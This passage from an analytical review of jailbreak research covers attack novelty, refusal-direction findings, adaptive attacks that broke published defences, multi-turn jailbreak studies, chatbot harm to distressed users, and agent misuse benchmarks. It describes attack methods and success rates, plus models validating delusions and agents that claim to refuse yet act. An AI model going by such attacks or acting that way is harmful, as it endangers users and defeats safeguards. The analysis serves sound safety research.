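Rando also points out that people who test defences still use the original GCG, not its slightly improved successors. If the improvements mattered much, evaluators would presumably have adopted them.

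In the final version of the post, on ICLR Blogposts, Rando argues that a jailbreak paper at a major conference should break a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, rather than repeat a known trick with a new story or encoding. Rando also welcomes work on new kinds of system, such as agents and models that accept images. But showing that a small change gets an attack past a patch adds little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

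ICLR Blogposts includes some replies to the argument. One is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work and tend to think their paper is the one worth writing. Rando agrees and recommends asking colleagues and reviewers for their views, but still thinks it helps researchers to ask themselves whether their paper is worth writing. Their poor judgment is a serious problem for advice that relies on self-restraint. Someone with a publishable result has little reason to decide that it is dull, so reviewers can probably do more than authors to change what conferences publish.

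Others replied that small improvements bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer those people to work on problems where they could make more difference. Another reply is that models are getting harder to break. Rando agrees that this is true in practice, but credits most of the improvement to commercial systems with many hidden parts, and notes that people have broken all of these systems in some way.

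### Where the main findings came from

Four findings about jailbreaks have strongly influenced later research. If Rando is right, we would expect them to have come from new ideas rather than from attempts to beat an earlier score.

Wei and colleagues hypothesized that jailbreaks exploit competing objectives or mismatched generalization. They designed attacks around these two causes, then altered the part of an attack that should matter if the hypothesis was right. For example, one attack restricted how GPT-4 could word its answer. When they reversed the restrictions, the attack failed on every request in the set. They also tested their best attacks on 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing them. The success rates were high, but they were mainly useful as evidence for the explanation.

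In July 2023, Zou and colleagues discovered with GCG that one attack can work on many models. They also had the new idea of using open models to search for strings that would work on closed ones. Willison tried one of the strings on ChatGPT that month, and it worked.

Later measurements showed that how well jailbreaks transfer between models depends heavily on the attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, used 13 attacks to create prompts against four models, then tried those prompts on three others. Average success rates on the three other models ranged from 4% to 43%. Three of the attacks typically did better on these models than on the original four, which Xu and colleagues think is because the original models had stronger safety training. They learned this by carefully comparing old attacks, without finding a new vulnerability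 or achieving a record success rate.

The third finding came from looking inside models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which we can think of as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also found that strings like those from GCG suppress this direction, which helps explain why the strings work.

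Later work has partly corrected the finding. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets contained dangerous requests, while others contained requests that were too vague to answer or asked for things the model could not do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had almost the same effect, making it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

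Removing the safety direction had a more limited effect, ending most refusals of dangerous requests but leaving models still refusing roughly 30–50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. So "one direction" approximates safety refusals well, but not refusal in general. Researchers still find it useful; for instance, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the method of Arditi and colleagues to study refusal in two more recent models.

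*Minionese* (2026) describes another refinement by Zhao and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it, and a defence could look for that signal. Xu and colleagues tested a defence that reads a model's internal state. On two small models, it cut the success rates of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96%.

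The last of the four findings is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared how models with and without safety training chose each successive token, and found by far the largest differences at the start. This helped explain several attacks that had seemed unrelated, including GCG, repeated random sampling and further training on harmful examples. It also led them to train a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it better at resisting several common attacks.

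All four findings began with a new idea, which supports Rando. They are not a fair sample, though, because people remember the papers that offered explanations, and nobody seems to have searched the incremental papers for overlooked lessons. Qi and colleagues also depended on other people's attacks and would have had little to explain without them. But they benefited from having several different kinds of attack, and ten more variations on GCG would probably have added nothing.

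A higher attack success rate can also be informative if it is high enough to change people's minds. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues combined human-written prompts with automated search, and their attacks succeeded almost every time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as evidence that weaker automated attacks had made models look more robust than they were, which an increase from 80% to 85% would not have shown.

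### Why chatbots are harder to study than image classifiers

In the standard problem for image classifiers, an attacker may change each pixel of a picture very slightly, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and tries to make the program label the picture wrongly. Schwinn and colleagues write this kind of problem as:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), for all x̃ in C(x)

Here x is the original picture, C(x) is the set of altered pictures that the rules allow, f is the classifier, and d measures how much its output changes. The result, δ*, is the most damage an attacker can do. Researchers can rarely calculate it exactly, but any successful attack gives a lower bound, and a mathematical proof can sometimes give an upper bound.

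Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models make adversarial machine learning problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Jailbreaks have no natural limit on the allowed inputs, because an attacker can send any text, and no agreed measure of success, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Without those definitions, researchers have little hope of proving that a defence works.

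Researchers also find it harder to search for the worst attack on a language model than on an image classifier. A computer can adjust pixels gradually, using the classifier's gradients to move towards a wrong label. It can't adjust words gradually, so automated searches for jailbreaks are slow, and skilled people often do better by hand. If an automated attack rarely succeeds, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak.

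For attacks on pictures, researchers had a simple check for faulty tests of a defence, which was to let the attacker change the picture without limit. Such an attacker should always succeed, if only by replacing the picture with a different one, so if the attack failed, the test was probably wrong. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not carry over to chatbots, because even an attacker who can write anything may need a lot of effort to find a jailbreak.

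Jailbreaks are hard to evaluate, both because answers are hard to judge and because companies update their models without announcing it, often to block a newly published attack. These updates protect users, but other researchers then can't repeat the experiment or tell whether the underlying weakness is still there.

The problem of small pixel changes fooling image classifiers remains largely unsolved after more than a decade, and Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on harder problems may bring no meaningful progress. They also consider the more hopeful view that progress may seem slow because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Another possibility they consider is that preventing jailbreaks is simpler in one respect, since a classifier has to recognise cats correctly in every picture, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers whatever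 the context. But they point out that an attacker can break a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions.

Rando and colleagues suggest each paper should state whether it investigates a real danger or aims to advance scientific understanding. An attack on a real system can be worth reporting even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely, but scientific work should concentrate on small, precisely defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring one type of harm at a time and using open models that others can test.

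They also want shared leaderboards, which is in tension with the complaint that jailbreak research has become a contest. A leaderboard would probably be more useful for defences than for attacks, as long as people kept inventing new attacks on the top-ranked defences.

### Why testers have to adapt their attacks

A defence can look strong because nobody has seriously tried to get past it. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt on a list of 100 known jailbreaks. An attacker who learns how the filter works could write a new prompt that gets through. Computer security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence and will design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack.

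Researchers working on image classifiers learned to do this after many failures. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later tests showed that most new defences were flawed, often by using standard attacks that existed when the defences came out.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most people working on language models had not applied this lesson. They tested defences on fixed lists of old prompts, or ran attacks such as GCG without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack to suit each of 12 published defences. They used several kinds of automated search and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

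The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and the other two against jailbreaks. One of those two adds protective text to the prompt, and the best attack on it succeeded 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model to resist, and the attack on it succeeded every time.

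Circuit Breakers looked much better when tested only against existing attacks. Xu and colleagues tried their 13 attacks on two models protected by it, and it cut the success rate by more than half in 22 of the 26 combinations. The defence that reads a model's internal state did even better in the same test, but its result needs the same caution because it too faced only existing attacks.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that took. Their automated attack on filters could also see how confident the filter was, which a company might not reveal. In one comparison, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The experiment is strong evidence that none of these defences is reliable against a determined attacker.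 It doesn't show that they are useless, and Nasr and colleagues say that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

These results weaken Rando's point about GCG. Evaluators may still use the original attack because its successors added little, but they may also do so out of carelessness. An unmodified attack from 2023 is a poor test of a defence designed to stop it, even if the later versions are no better.

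*The Attacker Moves Second* also complicates the distinction between finding a new vulnerability and exploiting an old one better. Nasr and colleagues say that they relied on existing attack ideas, which sounds like the kind of work Rando finds uninteresting. But they broke defences whose makers had reported them to be robust, which is the first thing Rando asks of a jailbreak paper. The choice of target can matter more than the novelty of the attack. (The support is not independent, since Carlini and another member of the team, Florian Tramèr, also worked with Rando and colleagues and commented on drafts of the blog post.)

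### Do newer papers meet the standard?

Xu and colleagues sort 34 representative attacks into seven classes by how they work. Nine are from 2023 and 25 are from 2024 or 2025. All but two of the newer attacks belong to a class that already had a member in 2023. Those two make small changes to the text of a request, such as reordering it. The number in existing classes falls from 23 to 19 if we move one 2023 attack, which builds a story within a story, from the conversational class to the class for role-play and similar strategies. Either way, most of the newer attacks use a familiar general approach.

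This is only weak evidence that the attacks are repetitive, because the classes are so broad. Sorting attacks on ordinary software this coarsely would put the later buffer overflow techniques that Rando admires in the same class as the original. But Xu and colleagues also examined the attacks more closely, and concluded that most rely on human-designed strategies and often reuse fixed patterns.

Their experiments provide a better test, because they ran 13 of the attacks on the same ten models with the same requests. Unlike scores in the ImageNet contest, the average success rates did not improve over time. They were 45% for the five attacks from 2023, 44% for the seven from 2024, and 42% for the only one from 2025. The most successful attack, at 67%, was from 2023 and hides the request inside another task.

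However, Xu and colleagues chose these attacks to cover different methods, not to represent each year's best work. Some newer attacks may also have been designed to use fewer resources or work more consistently. The averages therefore don't rule out that some attacks have improved since 2023, but they give little sign of general progress.

Results for individual models suggest that developers dealt with one weakness but left open another, which had been public since 2023. An attack that combines templates with automated search succeeded 91–97% of the time on four older or smaller models, but only 5% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on OpenAI's o1-mini or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yet the old attack that hides a request inside another task still succeeded 80% of the time on Claude and 69% on o1-mini. Xu and colleagues think newer models are sturdier partly because they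 reason about safety before answering, but did not test this.

Mia and colleagues tested which established findings still hold for modern models and agents. Using nine attacks on two small models, they confirmed that a model that refuses plain harmful requests well can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. This is useful but not surprising. They also found that an agent's final answer can be safe even when its plan, memory or use of tools is not. Research on that problem would more easily meet Rando's standard, because it concerns a new kind of system and a failure that tests of final answers miss.

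Both surveys list nearly twice as many attacks as defences (34 and 20 in Xu and colleagues, 116 and 63 in Mia and colleagues). This doesn't prove there are too many attack papers, since a defender has to guard against every weakness while an attacker needs only one. But researchers who want to break something have many defences to choose from, few of which have faced an attack designed specifically for them. Breaking one would take similar skills to producing another variation on GCG, and would teach other researchers more.

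People also have less need to make small improvements by hand, since the AI agent in *Claudini* could make them. Students may still learn a lot by making one themselves, so it is a good exercise.

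## Does testing one message at a time miss what happens in conversations?

Human testers who could hold a conversation have broken defences that stopped nearly all automated single-turn attacks, so tests of single messages have missed real weaknesses. The extra turns may not be why the testers succeeded, because they also had human skill and more chances. Conversations can also cause harm when nobody is attacking the model, and neither single-turn nor multi-turn jailbreak tests measure that harm.

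### The Scale AI study

The best-known evidence comes from Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) argued that single-turn tests are unrealistic because people normally exchange several messages with a chatbot. Experienced testers attacked four defended versions of the small model Llama-3-8B for the study, using 240 requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

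Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as a success only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on each request, including GCG and PAIR, and counted a success if any of the six worked.

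| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (reported by its makers) |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal state during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. DERTA teaches a model to refuse even partway through an answer. CYGNET is a commercial model that uses a form of Circuit Breakers.

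The paper's main claim, that humans succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that held automated attacks to single-digit success rates, is true of only two of the four defences. These are CYGNET and, if we count each automated attack separately, latent adversarial training. Humans succeeded only 52% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and individual automated attacks already succeeded 16–35% of the time against DERTA. The CYGNET comparison is the weakest of the four because Li and colleagues took the automated figure from the CYGNET developers' paper and may have used different standing instructions.

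Even so, humans beat the combined automated attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points on the other three defences. Automated attacks broke CYGNET less often than Circuit Breakers, but human testers broke it more often. A company choosing between the two by their automated scores could have picked the one that people found easier to break.

After removing sensitive material, Scale AI released 537 conversations in which the attack succeeded, containing 2,912 user messages, or about five per conversation. Some of these attacks target a fifth model, which its developers had trained to forget hazardous biology. The dataset also records each tester's main tactic, the time taken and comments on what worked. Li and colleagues suggest that the cost of human testers may be why most people who build defences test them only with automated attacks. This fits the complaint that researchers study what is cheap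 to study.

However, the study replaced both automated attackers with people and single messages with conversations, so we can't tell which change produced the higher success rates. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one turn, but nobody had asked the testers to be brief, so some of those attacks might have worked in one message. The testers could also start again as often as their time allowed.

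Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, and suggest that a later study could limit human testers to a single message. The automated attacks may simply have been weak, since Nasr and colleagues later defeated Circuit Breakers with an automated attack designed for it.

### Are extra turns just extra tries?

A conversation gives an attacker several chances to succeed. *AutoAdv* (2025) introduced an automated attack that succeeded 86% of the time within five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn. The paper attributes the improvement to gradual steering and to the model's defences weakening as the conversation goes on. But retries alone could explain much of the gap, since five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Five real tries would probably do somewhat worse, so the five-turn attack should be compared with five separate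 single-turn tries.

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025), Yang and colleagues compared automated multi-turn attacks with repeated single-turn attacks on models from the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families. After allowing for what an attacker can learn from a model's refusals, they found that the two worked about equally well. This seriously challenges the idea that conversations expose a separate weakness, at least when a machine writes the messages. We can't tell from this result whether skilled people gain more from a conversation than machines do.

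In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took Scale AI's 537 conversations and merged the user's messages from each into one message, using three fixed formats. They sent the original conversations and the merged versions to four models and scored the answers with a StrongREJECT judge.

| Model | Original conversation | Each merged format | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
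| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the single messages do better on every model. That comparison is unfair to the conversations because it gives the merged versions three tries and the original only one. It is fairer to compare each format separately, and the merged message then did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. So merging the messages made little difference overall to how often the attacks worked, although it made some answers less harmful. On GPT-4o mini, the share of answers with the highest possible score fell from 31.7% for the original conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% for the merged versions.

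This is good evidence that many attacks, once written, don't need a real exchange. But people wrote them while reading a model's replies. The test also slightly disadvantaged the original conversations, because their later messages responded to one model's answers and may not have suited another's.

### Attempts to separate turns, tries and tactics

By August 2026, researchers had published at least 45 methods for multi-turn jailbreaks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), so it is no longer fair to say that the field ignores conversations. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, the source of that count, is one of four 2026 studies of why these attacks succeed.

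In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five automated multi-turn attacks on four models with 159 HarmBench requests. They first gave each attack the resources its inventors intended, with up to 50 exchanges. Then they limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and did not let it restart in a new conversation. Success rates fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the rate for Crescendo, an attack that builds up gradually from harmless messages, hardly changed.

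The judges mattered even more. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the successes that three different judges accepted, the success rate of the Foot-in-the-Door attack on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. With both the tighter limits and the three judges, the Chain of Attack success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 11.3%. Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o, but on only 18.3% with GPT-5.

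The main experiments did not include single-turn attacks, so they can't show whether a conversation works better than a series of separate messages. Reacting to the model's answers seems to help, since the two attacks that held up best, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after seeing the last answer, while the other three plan their messages in advance. But an attacker can also react to answers with separate messages, as PAIR does.

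*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. Its dataset contains 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful requests. With one try each, the conversations succeeded more often than single messages aimed at the same requests, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In one category of request, the success rate was 44.8% higher with six turns than with one.

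These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of conversations over single messages. Song and colleagues kept the conversations that had worked on a group of test models, but took the single messages from a different attack program. The 44.8% also comes from the five categories where single messages had done worst, so we would expect the gap to be largest there even if some of it were chance. The judges also disagreed widely, with one reporting a success rate of 83.3% and another 26.6% for the same conversations with one small DeepSeek model.

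Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested more directly whether additional turns only give an attacker more tries. They compared a plain request, the same request repeated with small changes after each refusal, and a Foot-in-the-Door attack that began with safe, related topics. The conversations with repeated requests were about as long as those with the Foot-in-the-Door attack.

| Model | Asked once | Repeated with small changes | Gradual escalation |
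|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Gradual escalation did far better than repetition on every model, which appears to contradict Yang and colleagues. The two results could both be right if tactics matter a great deal and the number of turns matters little. The repeated requests in this test were plain, so it compared a carefully planned conversation with repeated blunt requests. Those requests were also made in one conversation, where a model that has just refused may be more likely to refuse again. Yang and colleagues compared conversations with repeated single-turn jailbreaks, which are a much stronger alternative.

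A second experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed only the order or content of the earlier messages. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the messages became steadily more harmful, 48% when they came in random order and 46% when they all stayed mild. This is better evidence that a conversation can do more than provide extra tries. But the increasingly harmful messages tied with the mild ones on two of the seven models, and with the random order on another. Every rate in this experiment is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the researchers used only about 50 requests, too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences. They conclude only that the results are "consistent with" some benefit from organising the conversation.

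In the most recent of the four studies, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the earliest user messages from successful attacks and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. An attack's "effective horizon" is their term for the smallest number of final messages that still gets about the same score as the full attack. If the last two messages of a four-message attack are enough, its effective horizon is two and the ratio to its full length is 0.5.

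Successful attacks with three or more turns had an average ratio of about 0.5 to 0.6. A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if the last message is enough, or 1 if it needs both. Two-turn attacks averaged 0.73 for one method and 0.68 for another, so about 54% and 64% of them needed only the last message and could have been single-turn attacks if the attacker had known what to write.

That condition is important, and Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge it. The removed messages may have helped the attacker find the final one, even if the model didn't need to see them. Luck also affects the measurement, because a model can answer the same message differently each time, and trying several lengths gives a short version more chances to work by accident.

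The study also casts doubt on the idea that models become easier to jailbreak as conversations get longer. Wei, Lee and Erichson continued failed attacks for five more turns, either from the full conversation or from its most successful point with the unnecessary earlier messages removed. Continuing the full conversation raised X-Teaming's success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and continuing the shortened one raised it by 17.4. Earlier refusals and unproductive messages apparently made the attacks harder.

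### Do these studies settle the matter?

None of these studies included the experiment needed to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the testers' skill. In that experiment, people and automated systems would attack the same models, with some limited to single messages and others free to hold a conversation. Every attacker would get the same number of answers from the model, and the same judges would score those answers. Until someone runs it, we can't say how much of Scale AI's result came from the multiple turns and how much from the testers' skill.

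The evidence so far suggests that conversations help most with finding an attack and are less often needed to carry it out. If so, single-turn research has missed less about what models can be made to say than its critics suggest, as long as it used strong attacks and allowed enough tries. The automated attacks in common use in 2024 often weren't strong.

Conversations still matter for defences, even if a single message could achieve the same result. A filter that reads one message at a time may not flag any part of a gradual attack. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues point out that some attacks can be recognised only by a monitor that reads the whole conversation, and that others split a request between separate conversations, which a company would have to connect to notice the attack. They analysed how the attacks work but did not test any monitors. Ha and colleagues tested a filter, LlamaGuard,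 which let through 66.1% of the original conversations and 57–59% when each was merged into a single message, depending on the format. The filter seems to have been slightly better at recognising an attack when all of it was in one message.

### Harm without an attacker

Some of the worst outcomes of long conversations happen when no one is trying to defeat a safeguard. A chatbot may gradually become less careful as a person in distress talks to it for hours or weeks. It may also keep agreeing with someone who develops a false belief, such as that they have made a great discovery or that strangers are watching them.

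OpenAI acknowledged the first problem in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

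OpenAI published the statement on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide. OpenAI later argued in court that he had got around its safeguards. The line between an attacker and a vulnerable user is therefore not always clear, and a company may call something misuse that a family sees as a failure to protect someone.

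In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of these users would have been unwell anyway and some may have found it helpful. OpenAI also reported that its latest models behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in a set of difficult long conversations, but it wrote the test and defined the intended behaviour itself.

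Testing single messages can miss much of what happens in longer conversations. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that suggested a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of simulated longer conversations. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and 86%. The single-message test alone would therefore have shown an improvement of only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 30 in the longer conversations. The two tests used different situations, so length may not explain the whole difference between their results.

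*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user becomes increasingly delusional. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and offered help or a warning in only about a third of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the user only hinted at the danger. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how such conversations affect real people.

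*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but that is still a lot of people if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. People also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its model to please users could make the problem worse without noticing.

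Jailbreak tests can't measure any of this, because they start from a list of requests that a model should refuse. Someone who is losing touch with reality may never make such a request. Asking whether a coincidence has a hidden meaning is harmless, and so is one sympathetic answer, but a hundred sympathetic answers may convince the person that the hidden meaning is real. A judge that looks for dangerous instructions would find nothing wrong with any of those answers.

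An attack success rate also counts refusal as the safe outcome, so a model could resist every jailbreak in HarmBench and still respond badly to a distressed user. A flat refusal can be a bad answer for someone who may need the chatbot to stay in the conversation, disagree gently and encourage them to contact someone who can help.

Multi-turn jailbreak tests don't show how models respond to vulnerable users over long conversations. Song and colleagues' test conversations end after at most six user messages, and the simulated user is always seeking a forbidden answer. Multi-turn jailbreaks and failures with vulnerable users may share a cause, since Li and colleagues note that developers often do refusal training on short, single-turn conversations. Training on longer ones might help with both. To check whether it helped vulnerable users, researchers would need realistic simulations of those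 users or access to real conversations, and companies hold nearly all of the real ones.

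## Did the focus on chatbots leave agents less protected?

The focus on chatbots probably did leave agents less protected in 2024, when models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out if they had a browser or other tools. By 2026 most leading models refused plainly malicious tasks, but agents could still do harm through a series of innocent-looking steps or by following instructions that an outsider had planted. Jailbreak researchers bear only part of the blame, because AI companies decide how to train their models, and research on agents grew quickly once people were using agents.

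### What changes when a model can act

If a chatbot writes a threatening letter, somebody still has to send it. An agent with an email account can also look up the victim's address and send the letter itself. A company can filter a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can't recall an email the agent has already sent or restore a file it has already deleted.

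Success therefore means finishing a task, and a judge who reads only the agent's messages can miss a success or report a false one. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) note in *Boiling the Frog* that an agent may write something reassuring while it weakens an approval rule, or write something alarming without changing anything.

The steps towards a harmful result may also look innocent individually. When an agent repeatedly guesses a stranger's password, for example, each guess can look like a normal login attempt, so a safeguard that checks each step separately could approve them all.

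Agents also read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. Training a model to refuse malicious users may not help against this, because the user is usually honest. Agents can also fail without an attacker. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money using an out-of-date account number. A filter that checks the agent's language would not catch this mistake.

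### Refusing in a chat but not with tools

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues wrote in *AgentHarm* (October 2024) that researchers had studied the robustness of language models "almost exclusively" in chatbots. They built a test of agentic misuse with 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight tools. In one, the user tells the agent to find a seller of fake passports and email an order.

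The tools are imitations, so the search returns invented websites and the email tool sends nothing. A checklist for each task covers points such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right person. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. An agent can earn partial credit for a task, and its "harm score" is its average across the tasks. A refusal scores zero, but so does a clumsy attempt that achieves nothing.

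Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 15 models, first with plain requests and then with a jailbreak template from earlier chatbot research. They changed the template slightly to mention tools and used it once per task.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
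| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% |

The jailbreak template worked well on most of the models. The exceptions were Mistral Large 2, which rarely refused even without a jailbreak, and the largest Llama model, on which the template had no effect. The jailbroken agents also stayed competent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it did not refuse under the jailbreak, and 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks.

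A simple defence helped some models. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, the harm score of the jailbroken GPT-4o fell from 72.7% to 9.5%, but Mistral Large 2's fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%. They did not adapt their jailbreak template to overcome the instruction, so an attacker who did might have more success with GPT-4o.

To find out whether the tools made the difference, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer in text. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent. But this evidence is limited. Each model appears to have faced only 44 tasks, since every percentage in the comparison is a multiple of 1/44. With the jailbreak, Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as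 an agent than in chat. They had also tuned the jailbreak template on an agent task, so it may have worked better on agents.

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. The researchers wrote 100 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a browser version. The chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version also gives an address and asks the agent to send the email. The agent used imitation websites for 77 of the requests and live sites for the other 23, which the researchers monitored in case they had to step in.

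Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% as an agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1 changed least, attempting 11% and 10% as agents.

Kumar and colleagues then tried four kinds of jailbreak from chatbot research on the requests that the agents had refused. The share of requests that succeeded by any method, including the plain request, rose to 100% for both GPT-4 models, 75% for Llama-3.1 and 41% for Claude 3 Opus. Most of the increase came from requests that people rewrote by hand. These rewrites raised the share for Llama-3.1 from 10% to 73%, while a ready-made GCG string raised it only to 17%.

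These rates count attempts, not completed harm, and the judge made some mistakes in both directions. The browser requests were also more specific than the chat ones, which might have made some models more willing to comply. But these issues probably don't explain the jump from 12% to 74%.

Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap. Agents read a lot of text, so the researchers put a long web page before the chat requests, but only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. Giving the models a list of tools to call also made little difference. The researchers suspect that developers had not included enough agent tasks in safety training. Some agents apologised, said they could not help and then clicked the button anyway. This would make sense if refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins, as Qi and colleagues found with chatbots.

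So several models refused harmful requests less reliably as agents than as chatbots, and jailbreaks written for chatbots still worked well on agents. Critics can fairly conclude that a company could learn little about its agent's safety from a good score on a chatbot test. But jailbreak research also supplied the attacks that exposed the problem. Academics who study chatbots don't choose a company's training data, and the models that held up best show that developers could have done more with the methods of the time.

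### How newer models behave

Li, Fung and colleagues gave 50 of the AgentHarm tasks to eleven models that were current in early 2026. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of 4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had 6%. Ten of the eleven scored 20% or less, and the other, Grok 4.20, scored 74%.

This looks like real progress on plain requests, although the scoring wasn't identical to 2024's and 50 tasks leave a wide margin of error. AgentHarm had been public for more than a year by then, so developers could have trained their models on similar tasks. The result also doesn't show how the models would respond to a good jailbreak.

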